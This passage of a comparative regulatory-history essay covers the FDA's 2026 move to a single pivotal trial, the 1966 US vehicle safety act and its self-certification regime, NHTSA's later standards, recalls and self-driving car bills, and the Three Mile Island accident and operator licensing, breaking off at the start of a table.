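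In February 2026 the FDA commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one pivotal trial would be the default requirement for drug approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept the arithmetic in favour of requiring two trials. But they argue that it applies to companies testing inert substances at random, whereas companies now usually know what a drug does in the body before they begin a large trial. They add that two badly designed trials can both mislead, and that a single pivotal trial may cost $30 million to $150 million. The FDA could still ask for a second trial if, for instance, nobody understood how the drug worked or the first trial measured only a short-term effect.

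The strength of this argument depends on how many of the drugs that reach a large trial actually work. Suppose that one in ten does, and that a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time. If 1,000 drugs each had one trial, 90 that work and about 22 that do not would pass, so a fifth of the successes would be false. If half the drugs worked, fewer than 3 per cent of the successes would be false. Requiring two trials would cut the false share to less than 1 per cent in either case, but would also reject about a tenth of the working drugs that had passed the first trial. Prasad and Makary in effect assume that modern biology has raised the share of good candidates, which may be truer for some diseases than for others.

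Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior FDA officials were also worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* quotes legal experts who were unsure whether the agency could set aside the two-trial standard altogether, although one thought the law might be flexible enough. AJMC, a managed care journal, points out that the change matters most for common diseases because the FDA was already approving many cancer and rare-disease drugs on one trial.

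In June 2026 the FDA put the approach into a revised draft of its guidance, which no longer describes the law as generally requiring two trials. A company may combine one sound trial with strong confirmatory evidence, or a highly persuasive trial with weaker evidence from early studies. It may still run more than one trial. Under the draft, the usual statistical threshold of 2.5 per cent may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work beforehand, and a less strict threshold may be enough where other evidence is strong.

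AMR.Solutions finds nothing "dramatically new" in the draft, but *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, says it could leave the FDA having to justify any demand for a second trial. The law firm's reading seems more accurate for a company planning its trials, since the company can now start with a plan for one trial and wait for the FDA to object. But the guidance was still a draft in August, and it would not bind the agency even in final form. Makary no longer runs the FDA, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December that the agency was again getting a temporary head.

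## 1964 to 1966: the vehicle safety act and the choice of self-certification

No single crash led to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which first let the federal government set safety standards for new cars in general. Road deaths happen a few at a time, in places far apart. Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* quotes President Truman, who said in 1947 that the whole world would have been shocked if the previous year's 33,500 victims had died together in one community. Truman called the challenge "no less urgent because it is less spectacular," but Congress took another 19 years to pass the Act.

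### Drivers, roads and a rising toll

Road deaths fell from 37,965 in 1956 to 36,285 in 1961, then rose every year to reach 47,089 in 1965. More driving explains only part of the rise, because Americans drove about 20 per cent more miles in 1965 than in 1961, while deaths went up by about 30 per cent. The death rate, which had fallen a long way since the 1940s, also rose, from 4.92 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1961 to 5.39 in 1964, before falling slightly to 5.30 in 1965. These are the government's revised figures. People at the time relied on higher ones from the National Safety Council, a private body that ran safe-driving campaigns and put deaths in 1965 at about 49,000.

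Ralph Nader, the lawyer who became the car industry's best-known critic, thought the rate per mile gave an illusion of progress. Deaths per 100,000 people had fallen only from 26.1 in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. The council's statistician replied that miles driven were the best available measure of exposure to the risk. Driving a given distance had become much safer, but Americans drove so much farther that the average person was almost as likely to die on the road in 1964 as in 1940.

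Car companies had long argued that the way to make driving safer was to improve drivers and roads. After Herbert Hoover's safety conferences in 1924 and 1926, campaigners spoke of the "three E's" of enforcement, education and engineering, and Nader complained that "engineering" had come to mean the highway. In 1954 President Eisenhower set up a traffic safety committee under Harlow Curtice, the head of General Motors (GM), and private contributions paid its executive director. In 1961 GM's president, John Gordon, called it "defeatism and wishful thinking" to concentrate on cars that would make collisions harmless. Kenneth Stonex, a GM research official, cleared fixed objects from within 100 feet of the company's test roads and wanted the same done on public roads, where Nader pointed out that the public would pay for the work instead of GM.

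Executives also believed that safety did not sell. Ford had advertised safety features in 1956, and Chevrolet outsold it. But Chevrolet outsold Ford in other years too, and according to Nader, Ford's own figures showed that the safety options had attracted buyers.

The industry's case had some merit. New expressways had far fewer deaths per mile than ordinary roads, and, as the National Safety Council told the Senate, seat belts help only if people wear them. But the federal Bureau of Public Roads found that the drivers who had accidents one year were almost entirely different from those who had them the next, so taking repeat offenders off the road would barely change the next year's total. Most crashes involved ordinary people who had made a rare mistake. Lectures were unlikely to prevent those mistakes, which strengthened the case for building cars in which people could survive a crash.

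### Standards already on paper

Engineers already wrote safety standards for cars through the Society of Automotive Engineers and the American Standards Association, but no federal law required companies to follow them. The manufacturers' association argued against a federal law, saying it would only duplicate these standards. More than half the states also had no vehicle inspection law, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings*.

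Congress had begun to regulate parts of the car, with laws requiring brake fluid (1962) and seat belts (1963) to meet federal standards. Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama wanted to go further and use the government's buying power to make cars safer. The House passed his bill in 1959 and again in 1962, but it stalled in the Senate. It passed in 1964 after Roberts agreed to support a bill on medical care for fishermen that Senator Warren Magnuson wanted.

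Roberts's law, U.S. Congress's *Public Law 88-515* (1964), barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles that lacked the safety devices required by its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA). On 30 June 1965 the GSA published 17 standards for 1967 models. These included standards for padded dashboards, seat belt anchorages, impact-absorbing steering wheels, stronger door latches, dual brakes and safety glass.

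The standards applied only to cars sold to the federal government, so companies could ignore them in the cars they sold to everyone else. Howard Pyle of the National Safety Council told the Senate that the standards were changing all cars anyway, but Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut flatly disagreed. Nader thought the standards were weak because the GSA had let company engineers comment on the final draft until it went to the printer.

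Even if they were weak, the General Services Administration (GSA) standards for government cars gave the government a text to start from. The 1966 Act told the Secretary of Commerce to issue the first standards for all new cars by 31 January 1967 and to base them on "existing safety standards". That deadline was less than five months after the Act became law, and no agency could have written a full set from nothing in that time. The Act also let the government set stricter standards for the cars it bought, but this practice seems to have lapsed by 1970, when the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the GSA "again undertake" advanced standards.

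### Ribicoff's hearings and Nader's book

Ribicoff had campaigned for traffic safety as governor of Connecticut. On 22 March 1965 his subcommittee opened hearings on what the federal government was doing about road deaths. It met on 11 days over exactly a year and heard 46 witnesses. One of the first was Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labor, who in a 1959 magazine article had blamed car design for many injuries. Moynihan drew on the work of William Haddon, a public health doctor who argued that researchers should study accidents as they study disease. On this view, finding the easiest point at which to prevent an injury matters more than deciding whether the driver was guilty.

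Nader worked for Moynihan as a part-time consultant from 1964. He also advised Ribicoff's subcommittee without pay while writing *Unsafe at Any Speed*, so the book and the hearings were not independent. The book came out on 30 November 1965. Its first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engined compact that GM had launched to compete with small foreign cars such as the Volkswagen Beetle. Nader argued that the rear of the 1960 to 1963 models tended to break away, so that drivers lost control and the car could roll over. He accused GM of covering this up and called it "one of the greatest acts of industrial irresponsibility in the present century" (quoted in Daugherty, 2026, *How Ralph Nader Changed Car Safety in America*).

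The rest of the book argued more broadly that a car should be a "second line of defense" for its occupants and anyone it hits, even if the driver is drunk or looking out of the window. Engineers can build in that protection once, whereas a safety campaign has to persuade every driver every day. Nader repeated this argument to the subcommittee on 10 February 1966 and asked for federal performance standards with inspection, a government research centre, better accident data, help for state investigators and more information for buyers.

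### General Motors and its detectives

Shortly before Nader's book appeared, GM hired a lawyer to investigate him, and the lawyer hired a private detective, Vincent Gillen. Gillen secretly recorded his instructions. According to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), the lawyer told him that GM wanted something on Nader "to get him out of their hair, and to shut him up". Investigators asked Nader's friends and relatives why he was unmarried and, because his parents had been born in Lebanon, whether he was anti-Semitic. Nader also reported harassing telephone calls and approaches from young women, including one in a supermarket cookie aisle. GM denied using women as bait.

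The day after Nader testified, two men came looking for him at the Capitol, and a guard became suspicious and alerted the police. When the subcommittee's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, heard about it, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

Newspapers and magazines published the story in early March. On 9 March GM admitted to a "routine investigation" into whether Nader was working for people who were suing it over the Corvair. Ribicoff summoned GM's president, James Roche, to testify on 22 March in front of television cameras. Roche said he had not known about the investigation at the time, but he took responsibility for it and apologised to Nader and the subcommittee. Ribicoff remarked that $6,700 worth of detective work had turned up nothing against Nader. The book, which had sold modestly until then, became a bestseller. In 1970 GM paid Nader $425,000 to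 settle his lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing.

### A stronger bill

President Johnson had sent Congress his own bill on 2 March, a week before GM's admission. It would have allowed, but not required, the Secretary of Commerce to set safety standards for cars. The administration's timetable would not have required new safety features before the 1970 models, according to the Levin Center, and Ribicoff asked whether Congress was going to watch 50 million unregulated cars leave the factories before then.

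Magnuson's Commerce Committee held seven hearings on the bill and made the standards compulsory, with a first set due by the end of January 1967 and a revised set a year later. On 24 June the Senate passed the bill by 76 votes to 0. The House committee extended the standards to trucks and buses and told the Secretary to write standards for used vehicles as well. The House passed its version on 17 August with no votes against, although accounts differ on whether 317 or 371 members voted for it. Negotiators from the two chambers mostly kept the stricter House text. The House approved the result by 365 to 0 and the Senate by voice vote, and Johnson signed it on 9 September.

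The industry at first opposed any bill. It then offered to accept one under which manufacturers and the states would set standards through the Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission, an interstate body, and the Secretary would have only discretionary powers. The Justice Department objected that this would leave the timing of new safety devices "largely in the hands of the industry". By the House hearings, after the detective story had broken, the companies were asking for mandatory standards but still wanted a large role for the commission. The final act only required the Secretary to consult it.

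The companies did gain one protection, since no state could keep a different standard where a federal one covered the same aspect of a car's performance. Johnson had warned state governors that the alternative was "50 different standards for 50 different states", and the prospect of a single set of standards probably made the law easier for manufacturers to accept.

### How the Act worked

The U.S. *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required safety standards to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective criteria. Self-certification depends on objective tests, because without them a maker could not know whether a government inspector would agree with its results. The standards govern performance, so they leave the design to the maker. The Act defined safety to include protecting people in a crash as well as preventing crashes, so Nader's second line of defence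 became part of the law's purpose.

A new standard would normally take effect between 180 days and a year after the Secretary issued it. Anyone it would harm had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

The maker had to certify to the dealer, on a label permanently fixed to each car, that the car met every standard in force. It was illegal to sell a car that failed a standard, but the certificate protected a dealer who did not know of the failure. It was also illegal to issue a certificate that the maker, using "due care", had reason to know was false, so a careful company needed test results or other evidence.

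The Act let the government buy and test cars, enter factories, and demand records and technical data, but it did not specify how many cars the government had to test. If officials found, before customers had bought a model, that it failed a standard, they could ask a court to stop its sale, and the maker had to buy the cars back from its dealers or supply the missing parts.

Makers also had to notify the first buyer of each affected car, by certified mail, of any safety defect they discovered, even one that no standard covered. The notice had to assess the risk and explain how to repair the defect. The Secretary could order a notice if he found a defect that the maker had denied or missed. But the maker did not have to pay for repairs once a customer owned the car.

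Each car sold in breach of a standard could bring a civil penalty of up to $1,000, with a maximum of $400,000 for a related series of violations. At the full penalty, a company reached the maximum at 400 cars and faced no further fines for that series. GM later paid Nader more than $400,000 to settle his lawsuit. Lost sales and private lawsuits were probably larger financial threats than the fines, since the Act stated that meeting a federal standard was no defence to liability under common law.

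At the signing ceremony, Johnson promised that every new car would be "as safe as modern knowledge knows how to build it". The Act required much less than that, because it set minimum safety standards.

### Why Congress did not require approval before sale

Congress gave no reason in the Act for leaving out premarket approval, and hardly anyone seems to have proposed it. Weingroff describes the hearings and the bill in detail but mentions no such proposal from Nader, Ribicoff, the administration or the industry. They argued over who would write the standards, whether the standards would be compulsory and how soon they would apply.

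Ribicoff certainly knew of approval as an alternative when he chose mandatory standards for cars. He had been Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, the department that included the FDA, from January 1961 to July 1962, while Kefauver's drug bill was before Congress. He doesn't appear to have explained his choice.

The most likely reason Congress chose self-certification is that the reformers thought they already knew what was wrong with cars. A drug reviewer looks for harm that nobody has yet seen, whereas Nader complained that companies knew how to make better brakes, collapsible steering columns and fuel tanks that did not burst, but were not fitting them. A published standard with a deadline addressed that complaint directly, without requiring an official to study each new model. Earlier laws on brake fluid, seat belts and government cars had also relied on standards, so Congress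 had a precedent to follow.

Government approval would also have been difficult in practice. The Act told the Secretary to study whether the government needed its own facility for traffic safety research and testing, and to report by the end of 1967. An approval system based on official tests would have needed laboratories from the start, and it would have had to test new models every year. Congress could have let officials review the companies' own data, as the FDA did, but any delay would have held up sales across one of the country's largest industries.

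European governments chose type approval. A national authority or an approved laboratory tests a sample of a new model, and the authority must approve the model before the maker can sell it. The maker then certifies that each car matches the approved type. Type approval can catch a failure before the first sale, but it gives less assurance about later cars if production departs from the sample.

### Whether a scandal did the work of a disaster

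The Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2017) explains the Act as a response to the rising number of road deaths, but the toll alone doesn't explain the date. An American was slightly more likely to die on the road in 1940, and Congress did not regulate car design then. In the early 1960s, deaths per mile driven began to rise. This was a worsening indicator, in Kingdon's terms, and it made it much harder to argue that driver education and better roads were gradually solving the problem.

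The scandal over GM's detectives cannot explain why there was a bill, because cars were already on the political agenda. Ribicoff's hearings began eight months before Nader's book came out. Johnson announced in January 1966 that he would propose a highway safety law, and on 1 February the Washington Post endorsed federal standards for car design.

They probably help explain why the law was so strong. Helen Kahn, who covered Washington for the trade paper Automotive News, wrote that September that the law was much tougher than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier. She described Ribicoff's first proposal as "mild" and thought the House had strengthened its version to avoid looking as if it had "sold out" to the industry. The companies' retreat fits her account. The 1964 election had also given the Democrats their largest House majority since 1936, so a fairly strong law might have passed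 anyway. But a large majority doesn't explain a vote of 76 to 0, and few politicians probably wanted to be seen on GM's side after Roche's apology.

The scandal was sudden and the whole country learned of it at once, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires, but it fits the rest of the definition badly. The immediate victim was one man, and the affair showed how a company treated a critic, not whether cars were dangerous. This damaged the industry's claim that the public could trust it to put safety first. The scandal seems to have helped get a law passed as well as a disaster would have, but only because the deaths, the hearings and the draft standards came before it.

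The Act was also poorly matched to the Corvair, the car that Nader made notorious. None of the GSA's 17 standards dealt with how a car handles in a turn, so a Corvair that met all of them would still have had the fault he described. The Secretary could write a handling standard, but the first set of standards had to come from existing ones. The duty to report defects fitted the Corvair best, but it applied only after the maker or the government had found the fault, quite possibly in cars already on the road. The standards were much closer to Nader's wider argument, since many of them protected occupants after the driver had lost control.

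## After 1966: vehicle standards, court rulings and the turn to recalls

President Johnson chose William Haddon to run the new vehicle safety agency, as Time's *Autos Set for Safety* reported. The agency, which became NHTSA in 1970, asked for proposals in October 1966 and published its first standards on 3 February 1967. According to *An Overview of Highway and Vehicle Safety Research* (Wolf, 1968), it relied mainly on the General Services Administration's standards for government cars.

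Carmakers protested, but The Press' *Safety in Motoring* reported in October 1967 that they were building most of the requirements into their 1968 models. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* uses NHTSA's own figures to show that much of the equipment was already common. Of the 18 life-saving car technologies that the agency later linked to its standards, 14 were each already in at least half of new cars when the relevant standard took effect. Nine of those 14 were covered by the first set of standards. The first standards therefore mostly extended existing good practice to every new car. Pickup trucks and vans often did not have to meet the same standards until years later.

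### One standard, step by step

In a head-on crash, the front of a car can push the steering column back into the driver's chest. One of the first standards required that the upper end of the column move no more than 5 inches towards the driver when the car crashed straight into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour. *Engineering to Meet Federal Vehicle Safety Standards* (MacDonald, 1968) discusses the engineering this took.

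A carmaker can crash prototypes or rely on calculations before it certifies a car. If a government contractor later crashes the same model and the steering column moves six inches, the car fails, although a carmaker that took due care may avoid a fine.

Because this test measures a length, two competent laboratories should get nearly the same result. The agency had far more trouble measuring what a crash does to a person.

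### The crash dummy in court

Standard 208 at first required only seat belts, and few people wore them. The Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) put use at 20 to 30 per cent for lap belts and 1 to 5 per cent for lap and shoulder belts together. From 1969 the agency therefore worked towards requiring "passive restraints", which protect occupants without any action on their part. In practice this meant airbags. By 1972 the agency's timetable called for full passive protection in new cars from August 1975. A car would have to protect dummies in frontal, angled and side crashes and keep them inside in a rollover.

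Chrysler, Ford, other carmakers and a group of importers challenged the standard. They argued that the agency could require only devices ready to install. The court disagreed, because that reading would let the companies decide how fast safety improved. It held that the agency could require technology that did not yet exist, and that the evidence supported its choice of passive restraints.

But the court sided with the companies on the test dummy. The 1966 Act required standards to be "objective", which the court took to mean that repeating a test under identical conditions must give identical results. The dummy's neck could be very stiff or very flexible and still meet the specification, which changed the forces on its head. Its chest could vary too, so a car might pass with the maker's dummy and fail with the government's. The agency had promised not to penalise a company if a difference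 between the dummies explained the failure, but the court called this promise "illusory" because officials would have to judge whether it did.

The court told the agency to specify a better dummy and to delay passive restraints until a reasonable time afterwards. Judge Miller, dissenting in part, thought "objective" meant only measurable, and that the agency could make the industry help develop the dummy. He feared the ruling would postpone a life-saving device indefinitely.

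The majority's position makes sense under self-certification, because a maker has to be able to predict the result of the government's test. An official who approves products before sale can use judgement to interpret imperfect tests, but NHTSA could not require a kind of protection until it had an exact way to measure it.

### Passive restraints from 1974 to 1986

The ruling left one alternative, an ignition interlock that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Most makers chose it for their 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Safety advocates estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned the agency from requiring interlocks or belt buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also gave itself a veto over future standards of this kind.

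The Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) recounts the history of the passive restraint requirement. Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended it in 1976. He thought the technology was feasible but expected the public to resist it, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, restored the requirement in 1977, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. At the time, NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981 Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened the question because the car industry was in financial trouble, and NHTSA withdrew the requirement.

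NHTSA explained that the industry's plans had changed. The agency had expected makers to put airbags in 60 per cent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981, makers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 per cent, mostly a type that owners could detach and leave detached. The agency doubted that this would raise belt use enough to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

All nine justices found this reasoning inadequate because the agency had not considered requiring airbags, the obvious remedy if detachable belts did not work. Five justices also thought the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly, since a person who reattached one would be protected on every later trip. The Court sent the question back to the agency without ordering it to require airbags. In 1984 the Transportation Department issued a new rule, which carmakers had to phase in over four years from September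 1986. The Justice Department later described the rule as the product of nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation.

The courts caused only part of this delay. The 1972 ruling held up the standard over a fault that engineers could fix, and the 1983 ruling saved it. Between the two rulings, Congress and two transportation secretaries did more than the courts to hold it back.

### The turn to recalls

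*The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) argues that the legal system pushed NHTSA away from setting standards and towards recalling defective cars. The agency lost six of the ten court cases over its standards between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted evidence from real driving that a new technology was practicable, which was hard to produce before the technology was in wide use.

Over much the same period, NHTSA won several cases about recalls. It had to show only that a part important to safety had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, not why the part failed or that anyone had been hurt. Congress strengthened NHTSA's recall power in 1974, in the same law that banned the interlock. The law required makers to repair defects free of charge as well as warn owners about them, doubled the penalties and let the agency issue subpoenas. The number of vehicles recalled rose from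 about 15 million in 1966–1970 to over 39 million in 1976–1980. In the mid-1970s, the White House began to demand cost-benefit analysis of new standards but not of recalls.

The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed this account before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He agreed that the agency had issued fewer final rules, averaging 49 documents a year in its first decade and 19 in the next. But he found that recalls had not increased after the agency lost court cases over standards or won cases over recalls, and that it had continued to issue a substantial body of rules. Mashaw and Harfst reply that most of the later rules had little effect. About 98 per cent of the cost that federal standards added to a 2001 car came from standards in force by 1974 or from later upgrades to two of them.

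The case that the agency stopped setting ambitious standards is convincing. It is harder to say how much the judges contributed, because Congress, the White House and angry drivers were also discouraging the agency at the time.

The overall benefit of recalls is uncertain. A federal survey in 2008 attributed only 2.4 per cent of crashes to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those involved poor maintenance rather than a defect. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public*, argues that nobody knows whether the benefits justify the costs. Mashaw and Harfst cite a statistical study that estimated that a recall cuts accidents in the affected model by about 10 per cent. The survey and the study could both be right, since a recall can matter a great deal to the owners of one faulty model but barely change the national number of crashes.

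### How many lives the standards saved

Americans drove more than three times as far in 2015 as in 1966, yet road deaths fell from 50,894 to 35,092. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rate dropped from 5.50 to 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles. Better roads and emergency medicine contributed, so the fall does not show how much the standards achieved.

The government's best-known estimate of lives saved by vehicle safety technology is by Charles Kahane of NHTSA. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* gives his total as 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, with more than 330,000 credited to seat belts. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* explains that the model starts from records of people who died and uses NHTSA's estimates of how well each technology works. For example, if belts cut the risk of death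 in a certain kind of crash by 45 per cent, and 55 people wearing belts died in such crashes, then about 100 would have died without them, so the belts saved about 45.

This measures what the equipment did, whoever was responsible for it. Mashaw and Harfst criticise an earlier, 2004 version of the study on this point. That version credited safety technologies with saving 328,551 lives up to 2002, and attributed only 44,483 of these to voluntary improvements. Yet makers had introduced all 18 technologies in cars before a standard required them. The study also compared actual deaths with the number expected if cars had kept their 1960 safety equipment and nobody had worn a belt. Many of the lives credited to belts also depended on state laws that made people wear them.

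The 2004 study estimated that, without the technologies, the death rate for people in cars and light trucks would still have fallen from 4.61 per 100 million miles in 1960 to 2.18 in 2002. The actual 2002 rate was 1.25. Most of the improvement therefore came from other causes, but without the technologies the rate would have been about three-quarters higher than it was. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of that difference was due to the law.

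Another objection is that drivers may respond to safer cars by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman, who had attacked the 1962 drug amendments, made this argument in 1975. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without the required equipment. Peltzman modelled death rates from before the standards, using factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the number of young drivers, and projected them forward. Actual deaths were about as high as the model predicted. His figures over time suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had increased. He concluded that drivers had offset the safety gains by driving less carefully.

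The injury researcher Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman's count of deaths outside cars included motorcyclists, at a time when motorcycling was growing fast. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber showed that reasonable changes to the form of the model could change its result from no effect to many lives saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav were able to run a better test in 2003 because states had passed seat belt laws at different times. They found that higher belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, though by less than NHTSA had assumed, with no significant rise in deaths among other road users. Some drivers may well take more risks in safer cars, but Peltzman's claim that this cancelled the whole benefit has not held up.

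### Certifying a car that drives itself

In 2025 and 2026, federal law had no separate approval process for automated driving systems. Makers certified automated cars against the same standards as any other car. Those standards covered crash protection and equipment such as brakes and seat belts, but none tested whether a computer could handle the whole task of driving. A company that added an automated driving system to a car that already met the standards needed no federal review of how well the system drove. NHTSA instead required crash reports and could order a recall.

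Cars without manual controls are harder to certify. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, certified a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals in 2022, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the vehicle met the standards. The agency closed the case in August 2025 by granting an exemption that let Zoox demonstrate the vehicles on public roads.

The main bill on the subject is the U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). It would prohibit the sale of an automated driving system unless the maker had prepared a "safety case", a set of claims backed by arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions the system is designed for, the hazard analysis and the criteria the maker used to judge performance. It would also have to show that the system can respond to pedestrians and emergency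 vehicles, obey traffic laws and, if it has no human to take over, stop safely.

Under the bill, the maker would have to give NHTSA the safety case only if asked, and could start selling without official approval. The maker would therefore need a file of evidence rather like a drug company's, but could certify its own product, as carmakers do. The bill would also bar states from banning systems that have a safety case, and stop federal standards from requiring manual controls in fully driverless cars.

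The proposed bill would require NHTSA to turn the duty to prepare a safety case into a federal standard by 30 September 2027. In *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley expects this standard to be very different from any earlier one. The 1972 dummy ruling suggests why such a standard could be hard to write. An official can easily check whether a company has completed a safety case, but two competent engineers may disagree about whether its argument is sound.

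A House panel advanced the bill on 10 February 2026 by 12 votes to 11. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that an industry group representing Waymo and others supported it and unions resisted it. But the wider vehicle bill that the Energy and Commerce Committee later passed had no major provisions on automated driving, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In June a separate transport bill, BUILD America 250, included similar rules for automated trucks and other commercial vehicles.

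## 1979 and after: what Three Mile Island changed in a licensed industry

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. It was the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power. The plant had a federal licence, as did each of the four men who first responded in its control room. Congress had required both kinds of licence since 1954, so the accident changed what companies and operators had to show to get and keep a licence, rather than creating a testing mandate as the elixir deaths had.

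### How the core melted

The plant's second reactor was close to full power when, just after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators removed less heat from the reactor, so the water cooling the core grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. So far the equipment had worked as designed. But the radioactive material in the fuel still produced about 6 per cent as much heat as before, so the core still needed cooling.

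The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The operators thought the valve was shut because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light indicated only that the electric power that opened the valve was off.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The operators had no instrument that showed the water level around the core. They relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and that level was rising. They had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control, so they shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. But the reactor was losing water, and as the remaining water began to boil,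 steam pushed more of it into the tank, which made the system look full.

There were other signs of a leak. The drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the crew was used to high readings because a valve had been leaking slightly. About 100 alarms went off within minutes. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," said Craig Faust, one of the operators. By the time somebody closed a backup valve, at 6.22 a.m., the top of the core was out of the water. The crew did not turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour.

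Very little radiation reached the public. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the roughly 2 million people around the plant received about 1 millirem on average, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was under 100 millirem, less than people there normally receive from natural sources in a year. Studies by Columbia University, the University of Pittsburgh and others found negligible effects on physical health. About 2,000 people sued the plant's former owners. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an industry fact sheet, a federal appeals court dismissed their cases in 2003 because they had not shown that they received a harmful dose.

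Nobody could be sure of this at the time. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near meltdown, had opened 12 days before the accident. Walker describes how residents got conflicting information from the authorities and sometimes exaggerated reports from the press. Two days after the accident began, the governor advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave, and many other people left too. The accident was clearly a focusing event in Birkland's terms, and for the people outside the plant it was also a near miss.

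### Warnings that did not reach the control room

A similar accident had nearly happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and the operators, like those at Three Mile Island, saw the pressurizer level rise and cut off the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the core was unharmed.

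Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, realised that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. In February 1978 he urged the company to send its customers clear instructions, but it had sent none by the time of the accident 13 months later. The NRC had also looked into the event but had not warned other plants about what the operators did.

The NRC had published a more general warning in 1975. The Reactor Safety Study, by a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the probabilities of many different accidents, much as Farmer had proposed in Britain. It found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk of a core melt than the huge pipe break that licensing reviews focused on. But most of the argument about the study was over its headline estimate of one core melt per 20,000 years or so of reactor operation. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew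 its endorsement of the study's summary, which critics said made the numbers look too certain.

According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing History*, Forrest Remick of Penn State University complained in 1975 that operator training concentrated on passing examinations, often by rote, instead of on understanding reactors. Remick had worked as an operator, a trainer and an examiner.

### Good marks on the wrong test

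Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny. The Kemeny Commission found that the plant's training programme met the NRC's standard. Candidates from the plant had scored above the national average on the NRC's examinations and operating tests, but their training had not prepared them for the accident.

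The commission called the training the NRC allowed "shallow". The NRC set no minimum education for operators and no qualifications for their instructors. It also averaged marks across sections of the examination, so a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still get a licence. Operators practised on a simulator at Babcock & Wilcox, but the company had not programmed it to show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, which is what the crew saw that morning. The simulator training also did not cover accidents in which several things failed at once.

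Operators at Davis-Besse had misread the same signs in the same way, which makes it much more likely that the fault lay in what the industry taught and the NRC examined than in the particular crew at Three Mile Island. The NRC needed to test whether operators could work out what was happening in a reactor when their instruments seemed to contradict each other. Making the old examination harder probably would not have helped.

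The NRC's own staff came to a similar view of the whole licensing system. Their *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) concludes that regulators and companies had put an "overwhelming emphasis" on safe design and too little on safe operation. It compares this with car safety since the 1960s, where federal standards had made cars safer while governments did much less to improve drivers. The task force thought the country had accepted a very high risk of death on the roads as a result, and would not accept such a risk from nuclear power.

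This resulted from the older habit of reviewing reactors on paper against the worst credible accident. At Three Mile Island, the safety equipment could have coped with the leak if the operators had left it running.

### The action plan

In 1980 the NRC turned the findings of the inquiries into an action plan. That November it set out the approved requirements in NUREG-0737. The table compares the main ones with what had gone wrong.

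| What went wrong | New requirement | Match |
|---|---|---|
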